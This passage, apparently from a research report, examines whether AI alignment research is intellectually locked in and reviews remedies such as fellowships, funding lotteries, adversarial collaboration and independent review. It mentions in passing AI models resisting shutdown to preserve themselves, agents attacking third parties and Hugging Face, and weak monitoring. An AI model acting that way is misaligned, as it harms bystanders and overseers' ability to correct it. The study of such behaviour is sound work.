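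2. Support for a claim stays within one circle. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) offers an index of how far biomedical ideas spread to distant research groups and topics. Ideas that spread little tended to become popular early and then drop abruptly, while cancer immunotherapy spread widely before it attracted much attention. Danchev's team saw the danger in drug-gene claims that only a centralised group had confirmed. But an idea can go out of fashion without being wrong, and a sound result may stay in one laboratory because nobody else has the equipment.

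3. Contrary results disappear from citations. Researchers can measure this by mapping a claim's citations, as Greenberg did for a muscle disease. Sometimes a contrary paper deserves neglect, as Eddy Palmer's flawed search for stomach bacteria did.

4. The theory explains results only after they arrive. The test is to count the predictions that researchers published in advance, that rivals didn't share, and that came true. Opponents of continental drift failed it with their sunken land bridges. Urbach's verdict on IQ research shows how this sign can mislead.

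5. Failed predictions cost nothing. Someone would have to keep a list of dated predictions and check whether the people who got them wrong became less confident or lost funding and influence. When patients died after radical mastectomies, some surgeons just removed more tissue. Yet astronomers were right to keep Copernicus's theory for nearly three centuries while they failed to detect the shift in the stars' positions that it implied. The shift was real, but too small for their telescopes until 1838.

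6. Doubters leave. A study could record people's views when they join and compare how many doubters and believers remain a few years later. Rachael Neve and Malú Tansey both moved away from Alzheimer's research after conflicts with its leaders. Doubters also leave because they wanted better pay, or because the evidence went against them.

7. Newcomers can't state the rival view fairly. One test is to ask them to write the best case for it, pair each answer with one by a real supporter, and see whether other supporters can tell which is which. No historical case includes such a test, but the surgeons who learned to judge a mastectomy by the skin graft and the node count seem to have heard little of the case for smaller operations. The sign means nothing once a rival has been refuted. Few medical students today could argue well that HIV is harmless, and they don't need to.

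8. Critics get answers about their credentials. Coders who don't know the outcome of a dispute can sort replies by whether they address the evidence or the critic's status, motives and manners. A grant reviewer held it against Ruth Itzhaki that few of her papers had appeared in leading journals. Credentials are a fair consideration when a critic lacks basic knowledge, as did the magistrate whose article on AIDS impressed Thabo Mbeki.

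### Applying the signs to alignment research

In the table, "unmeasured" means that the field's main surveys and studies, such as those by AE Studio, Coefficient Giving and the Princeton team, didn't measure the sign.

| Sign | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same people fund, review and advise | Present | METR, AI companies, the main donor and a US government body have close ties, though public money now exceeds philanthropy |
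| Support stays within one circle | Present, but weakening | Overlapping authors wrote most of the early papers on scheming; Britain's institute has since reported related behaviour |
| Contrary results disappear from citations | Unmeasured | The largest map of safety papers counted subjects, not citations |
| Explanations come only afterwards | Absent for current models | The attacks of July 2026 matched earlier warnings; claims about superintelligence remain untested |
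| Failed predictions cost nothing | Unmeasured | Several of Yudkowsky's predictions failed, but no study has tracked the consequences |
| Doubters leave | Unmeasured | A few people have described leaving student groups, and the surveys reached only those who stayed |
| Newcomers can't state the rival view | Unmeasured | AE Studio's respondents misjudged their own colleagues' timelines, which is a related failing |
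| Critics get answers about credentials | Unmeasured | Carla Zoe Cremer said outsiders needed an insider's backing, but many commenters answered her with arguments |

Both signs of lock-in that are present concern independence. They justify giving the field's agreement less weight than its size suggests, but they are weak evidence that its conclusions are false. HIV researchers were right that the virus causes AIDS, though they also marginalised dissenters.

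The known signs establish little, as a rough calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose one field in ten is locked in, and each sign appears in 80 per cent of locked-in fields and 40 per cent of healthy ones. Two signs present and one absent raise the chance of lock-in from 10 per cent to about 13. If the other five were all present, the chance would rise to about 83 per cent, and if all were absent, it would fall below 0.1 per cent. The calculation exaggerates the signs' combined effect by treating them as independent, when a field whose funders also review its work may be more likely to lose its doubters. Even so, most of the useful information is clearly still missing.

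### Data that would fill the gaps

The easiest gap to fill is probably whether newcomers to alignment understand rival views. Researchers could recruit 100 newcomers and 100 people who reject the takeover story, and ask them to write the case against it. Critics would then read the answers in pairs, one from each group, and say which came from a real critic. If they were guessing, they would get 60 or more of the 100 pairs right only about 3 per cent of the time, so a score that high would suggest that newcomers don't understand the other side. Researchers should also run the test in reverse, because critics may describe alignment researchers' views just as badly.

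Finding out whether doubters leave would take longer. MATS and the university groups could ask entrants what they believe about AI risk, then contact them every year, including those who quit. Small differences in departure rates can shift the balance of opinion. If a field starts with equal numbers of doubters and believers, takes in nobody new, and loses 20 per cent of the doubters and 10 per cent of the believers each year, doubters will make up only 36 per cent of the field after five years, even if nobody changes their mind.

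To study citations, researchers could choose one influential claim, such as that models resist shutdown to preserve themselves, and trace every paper and forum post that supports or disputes it. *Micropublications* proposes a common format in which authors cite particular claims instead of whole papers, which would divide the work of building citation maps like Greenberg's among many people. Researchers could use the same papers and posts to code replies to critics. Funders have the best data on who reviews whom, and could release reviewers' scores for rejected proposals with the names removed.

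Alignment researchers and their critics need a shared public record of their predictions. Both could give probabilities for the same events, such as whether the next generation of models will attack third parties during tests after developers have given them clear limits. Their scores would show whose theory predicted better, and later grants and citations would show whether anyone lost funding or influence for being wrong. The errors would also provide a first estimate of r, both among insiders and between insiders and outsiders. That estimate would apply only to questions that resolve within a year or two, and people who err independently about next year's models might still make the same mistake about superintelligence.

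## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

While researchers gather that evidence, funders and programme organisers are already trying to make alignment research more varied. Some try to change who enters the field, and others try to change how it funds, debates and checks ideas. The best sign that a remedy worked would be that somebody tested a promising hypothesis the field would otherwise have ignored. Hardly anyone has looked for such cases, so most of the evidence on remedies concerns things that are easier to count, such as satisfied mentors and the backgrounds of grant winners.

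### Bringing in people from other disciplines

The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began in 2022 and is run by the organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. It recruits researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and political theory. Each fellow spends about three months on a project with a mentor from alignment research. Most fellows have a doctorate or are close to finishing one.

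In 2023 the fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and organising it took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, according to Nora and Dusan, who ran it. One fellow, who had studied how army ants hunt together, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single model lacks. That question looks well chosen now that hundreds of AI agents have joined in an attack on Hugging Face. Another fellow, a law professor, worked on how liability law could reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

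The clearest case of a newcomer noticing something that insiders had missed may come from the 2024 fellowship. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, the tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns. He found that the patterns do not occur independently, which PIBBSS describes as a challenge to basic assumptions about these tools. This is a single example, and the organisers chose to highlight it. Clarke was also working in interpretability, already one of the field's most popular subjects.

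Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome in 2024 gave it at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to mentor again. But a mentor may be most pleased with a fellow who advances the mentor's own agenda. The programme's 2024 organisers reported that fellows had become better integrated into the AI safety community and worked more on present-day systems. The organisers planned a better balance of research directions for later years. Newcomers need to learn what alignment researchers already know, but a programme that teaches this too well could make them lose their outside perspective within three months.

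The fellowship has also had trouble reaching some disciplines. Nora and Dusan wrote that they had made more headway with neuroscientists and evolutionary biologists than with people who study social systems. Gillian Hadfield had complained about the same gap.

The cost per person is modest. PIBBSS announced that about 20 fellows are due to spend November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town on $3,000 a month, so three months of stipends come to about $180,000. Flights, housing, meals, an office and staff are extra. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to PIBBSS totalling $1,686,290, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The field's main donor has therefore paid to diversify it, but a programme that depends on that donor does little to make the field financially independent.

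### Why Refine failed by its own standard

In 2022, the London AI company Conjecture ran a more ambitious programme, an incubator called Refine. It looked for people with "unorthodox shapes of minds" and aimed to help them develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. Two of the five participants ended up pursuing their own ideas, though not radically different ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the organiser scored the programme 0 out of 5 against its original target.

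All of Refine's participants still said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Refine is therefore a good reason to discount satisfaction surveys, including those of PIBBSS, because people can enjoy a programme and learn a lot from it without producing the variety it was meant to create.

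The organiser mainly blamed recruitment. Refine had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so it attracted people who were alike in many ways, and a linguist or sociologist was unlikely to apply. He also thought that he should have selected more strictly for people who generate their own ideas, and that participants should have begun by attacking existing models of the problem. He planned no second cohort, partly because he had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, which he thought put off the harder work of finding out what would solve alignment.

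Refine can't show that outsiders fail to produce new agendas, because it had only five participants and hardly any were real outsiders. It does show that an organiser who sincerely wants unusual people can still recruit typical ones by advertising in the usual places. PIBBSS also posted its 2026 calls on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but it names linguistics and media studies among the fields it wants, and Refine's organiser acknowledged that PIBBSS's fellows were more varied than his own.

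### Finding out whether fellowships change anything

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited PIBBSS and 16 similar programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). She found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part, and that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She estimates that at least $70m has gone into such programmes.

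Without a comparison group, a programme can take credit for careers that would have happened anyway. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that about 80 per cent still worked in AI safety. But 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might have entered the field without the programme. The same is true of variety. If an ecologist was already looking for a way into alignment research, PIBBSS may not have made the field more varied by admitting her.

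Thomas-Walters suggests a cheap way to test whether a programme makes a difference. Programmes usually score applicants and reject most of them, and people just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below. If those just above it are much more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. The same study could test for variety by having independent readers compare the two groups' research topics without knowing who was admitted.

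One programme is too small for a comparison of fellows and near-misses. If 60 per cent of 18 fellows and 40 per cent of 18 near-misses ended up in the field, the difference would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 16, so it could easily be luck. With 200 people in each group, the standard error would fall to about 5 points and the same difference would be convincing. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling applicants across programmes. The programmes would also need consent, or another legal basis, to reuse applications for research.

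Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme aims to speed strong candidates into AI safety careers, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but had not published the results. When commenters suggested randomising admissions, MATS objected that the field has only a few years and can't risk training slightly weaker fellows. That is a real drawback of randomising, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, whom the programmes have already accepted or rejected.

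### Opening the money to other fields

A funder can reach established researchers who would never apply for a fellowship. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a group of governments, charities and companies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. By then the fund had grown to £27m, an average of £450,000 per project, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m.

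The £27m is a lot of money for technical alignment research. It is about $36m at the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at about $12m. However, recipients will spend the £27m over more than one year.

UK AISI organised its call by discipline. In *Our priority research areas*, it invites readers to go straight to the questions for their own field, so an economist need not learn the alignment literature first. The institute also says it deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. The winning projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields, though the announcement doesn't give a count for each discipline.

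- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues will use the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems. One of their questions is what happens if designers can make a system forget, which they can't do with a human employee.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

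The Alignment Project addresses sameness of method more directly than it addresses shared beliefs about what could go wrong, because its projects vary more in their methods than in their hypotheses. Every project must help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt or to design systems that don't attempt them. Ben Van Roy, for example, will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A sociologist who thought the main danger lay in institutions that come to depend on faulty AI would have found it harder to fit the call.

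The funders aren't fully independent of the field's other employers either. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so this backing doesn't mean the companies influenced the choice of projects. But researchers who want to argue that these companies should stop building more powerful models might reasonably look elsewhere for money.

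It is too early to judge the results, and the programme may not continue in the same form. The institute had expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Economists and mathematicians who won a single grant may return to their old subjects when the money runs out.

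### Reserving money for rival hypotheses

A funder that wants different hypotheses, as well as different methods, could set aside a fixed share of its budget for them. The worked example based on Kitcher's model shows why this might reduce the leading approach's chance of success only slightly. In the example, 100 researchers all work on approach A. Moving ten of them to B lowers the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points if A is right, and raises it from zero to 39 per cent if B is right. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the leading approach has more people than it needs and the rival can make progress with a small team.

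Money reserved for unorthodox work can still fail to reach it. The Alzheimer's Association, for example, refused Ruth Itzhaki a fellowship meant for such work. To prevent this, a funder would have to choose reviewers who don't depend on the leading theory, and judge proposals by whether the experiment could settle a question rather than by whether its hypothesis is likely to be true. Growth makes it easier to fund unorthodox work, as it did when the Alzheimer's drug pipeline diversified mostly by adding projects.

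Someone also has to decide what counts as a serious rival. If the rule is too loose, money could go to people like Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS. One safeguard is to fund a single decisive test at a time, such as the small trial of Ruth Itzhaki's hypothesis that herpes contributes to Alzheimer's disease, and to stop funding an idea if it fails its test.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the funder picks the winners from those at random. The aim is to stop small differences in reviewers' tastes from determining who wins. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used this method since 2022 for research grants of £10,000.

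The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports early signs that the lottery's winners were more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that by January 2025 many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants seemed to accept the outcome more readily. This suggests that a lottery can change who applies as well as who wins, perhaps because people who expect reviewers to be biased think it gives them a fairer chance.

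These results compare the years before and after the change, so other events could explain part of the difference. Stafford (2025), who studies how funders could test such schemes, distinguishes this kind of comparison from a true experiment. He suggests measuring, among other outcomes, whether the winning projects are innovative or conservative. This outcome matters most for monoculture, but the Academy's early results describe only the people who won and don't cover their ideas.

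A lottery would help some unorthodox proposals but not others. Suppose a funder receives 100 applications, can fund ten, and judges 40 good enough to enter the lottery. An unusual proposal that reviewers rank 30th has no chance under ordinary selection and a one in four chance in the lottery. But a proposal that they rank 60th because they find its hypothesis absurd would not enter the lottery. Itzhaki's reviewers could have rejected her under either system.

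A lottery mainly hurts the strongest applications. In the same example, it cuts the fifth-ranked proposal's chance of a grant from certainty to 25 per cent. How much the funder loses depends on how well reviewers can tell the best proposals from good ones. They may not do this very reliably, since the rankings in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues depended heavily on who did the reviewing. A lottery can also save work. *Partial randomisation trial extended* reports that the British Academy hoped to reduce the burden on assessors and applicants. A rise in applications would cancel some of the saving for assessors.

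### Getting rivals to agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and write down beforehand which results would count against each side. This makes it harder to explain away unwelcome results, a practice Lakatos considered a mark of a degenerating research programme.

The best-known recent example tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a network combines information, and its supporters located the most important network at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and the Cogitate Consortium reported the results in 2025 in *Adversarial testing of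 global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The consortium showed 256 people images for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Some of each theory's predictions were correct, but other important ones were wrong.

- Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The recordings didn't show this.
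- Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared as well as when it appeared. The second burst was mostly missing. The front of the brain also carried less information about some features of the image than the theory required.

The leading supporters of both theories kept their views. They could argue that the failed predictions concerned details of how the brain works rather than the theory's core. The project took about seven years from planning to publication, which is longer than some alignment researchers expect to have. But it gave scientists with no theory to defend a public record of what each side had predicted and which predictions failed.

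The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, tried the method on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the subject, put the chance at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussion.

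The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as an evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. The two groups apparently disagreed less about the next few years than about what would follow, so no short-term result could resolve much of their disagreement. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would seriously harm humanity within the next thousand years, with median estimates of 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the worried.

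These results suggest using adversarial collaboration for narrow disputes about present systems. Critics and alignment researchers could agree beforehand on what evidence would show that a model resists shutdown to preserve itself, and what would show that conflicting instructions confused it. Such a study could take weeks, and it would resolve one dispute without requiring anyone to revise a whole worldview. The results would also be useful to people who had not yet made up their minds.

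### Checking by other teams

Independent checking needs only someone who can examine the evidence and has no stake in the result, whereas adversarial collaboration needs two sides that are willing to work together. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of eight principles for independent checking in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. For example, researchers should register their hypotheses in advance, publish failures alongside successes, disclose funding, and arrange at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim. Reviewers would score each principle as absent, partly met or met.

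Navaie ran a pilot to find out how much of this already happens. He coded ten alignment papers for five practices.

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Met the standard for disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
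| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

Ten papers is a small sample. When a study finds no cases among n papers, the upper end of this kind of interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 28 per cent for ten papers. If Navaie found none in the 30 or more papers planned for the full study, the upper end would fall to about 11 per cent or less. The interval allows only for chance in the choice of papers. Navaie did all the coding himself, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. In a separate audit of eight papers, coders using the full scoring system agreed well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

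The zero is also hard to interpret, because Navaie counted a paper as verified only if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its own central claim. Few papers in any science could do that, since other teams usually try to replicate a result after it is published. It would be better to take influential papers that are a few years old and count how many of their claims anyone has since tried to replicate. Still, if authors rarely arrange outside checks before they publish, companies and governments may start to act on results when they have only the authors' word for them.

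Following the code would take researchers time, and a team that adopted it alone would publish more slowly than its competitors. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and therefore addresses funders, laboratories and conferences as well as individual researchers. Companies would also have to reveal more about their models, so he includes a graded system for withholding dangerous or commercially confidential material. Hostile replication is good at catching errors and selective reporting but is less likely to expose an assumption that both teams share.

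### How independent is METR?

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows how critical a reviewer from the same community can be. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

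METR's staff had strong ties to AI companies and to the field's main funder, but they were willing to criticise a leading company in public. Their closeness may also have helped. Anthropic showed METR confidential examples, left out of the public version, that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. A critic without access to those examples couldn't have discovered this.

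Criticism from a friendly reviewer deserves more weight than approval. Suppose such a reviewer finds serious fault with 50 per cent of bad reports and 5 per cent of good ones. Finding fault multiplies the odds that a report is bad by ten, but a clean verdict multiplies the odds that it is good by only 1.9, because the reviewer also passes half of the bad reports. These rates are invented, but by this reasoning METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are stronger evidence than its agreement that the risk was low.

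The agreement also matters less because METR and Anthropic share many ideas about what a dangerous model would look like, so they might both overlook a danger that neither had imagined. A company could get a better check by giving the same access to a second team from another field, such as engineers who investigate aircraft accidents. That team would need time to learn how language models work and would make mistakes that METR wouldn't. As the calculation with the eleventh researcher showed, a less accurate reviewer can still add more than another insider if their mistakes differ.

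### Teams of different AI systems

People from other fields are scarce and take a long time to train, so some philosophers hope that AI systems could supply the missing variety. Singer and Garzino Demo proposed in February 2026 that AI developers build communities of different systems instead of looking for one superior model. Some systems would pursue unlikely hypotheses while others checked the evidence cautiously. Separate groups of systems could work without seeing one another's reasoning and then try to replicate the results. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make the systems differ.

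1. Run several copies of one model with more randomness in their answers, so that some try less obvious ideas.
2. Give the copies different roles. One might reason as an economist and another as a political theorist.
3. Use models with different training data or different internal designs.

The first two methods require few resources, but Singer and Garzino Demo concede that a model asked to criticise itself will usually still have the gaps that caused its mistake. They put most hope in the third, since systems built differently should be less likely to fail in the same way. They also argue that AI teams avoid the friction that makes varied human groups hard to manage, and that the computing required is often negligible.

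Using models with different designs may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the replays of the British testing incident, models from several companies also behaved much like Mythos 5. Most companies train on similar text from the internet, so their systems may have absorbed the same assumptions about AI, including those of the alignment community.

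Singer and Garzino Demo support their proposal with models and historical examples rather than a trial of AI teams. Some of that support is weak because it relies on Hong and Page's disputed theorem and on the version of the ulcer story that Radomski and colleagues corrected. Researchers could easily test the proposal directly. They could ask a team of different AI systems and a team made up of copies of one system to list hypotheses about how alignment could fail, then have people from several disciplines judge which lists contained plausible ideas that the field had not studied.

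### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce monoculture or its effects. Low-ranked remedies might still be the most useful, because several have hardly been tried.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent checking | Independently supported drug-gene claims replicated more often; METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's case | Time, and access to confidential material | What follows recruitment |
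| 2. Agreed tests between rivals | Exposed failed predictions in both theories of consciousness; changed few minds | Years of work for large questions | What follows recruitment |
| 3. Partial lotteries | More varied applicants and winners; no results on their ideas | Some of the best proposals lose | Mostly what follows, but also who applies |
| 4. Fellowships for other disciplines | Some promising projects at PIBBSS; Refine missed its target; no comparison groups | Stipends, staff and mentors' time | Recruitment |
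| 5. Open calls to other fields | 60 Alignment Project grants, with results still to come | About £450,000 per project | Both |
| 6. Reserved money for rival hypotheses | Support from models; one charity's attempt rejected an unorthodox applicant | A small loss to the leading approach | What follows recruitment |
| 7. Teams of different AI systems | Arguments only, and signs that models share errors | Computing time | The range of hypotheses people consider |

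Independent checking comes first because Danchev and colleagues measured whether claims held up, which is close to the desired outcome, although their study couldn't prove that independence was the cause. Nobody has comparable evidence for any attempt to change recruitment, partly because such attempts take so long to produce results. A neuroscientist who enters the field this year may need several years to produce a new idea and get others to test it.

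Changing recruitment alone may also achieve little. A sociologist who completes a fellowship will probably still need money from the usual funders and approval from the usual reviewers, and if they find her hypothesis strange, she can adapt it or leave. Reserved funding would give her a reason to stay. But reserved funding also depends on recruiting people like her, because researchers already in the field can't propose a rival hypothesis that none of them has thought of.
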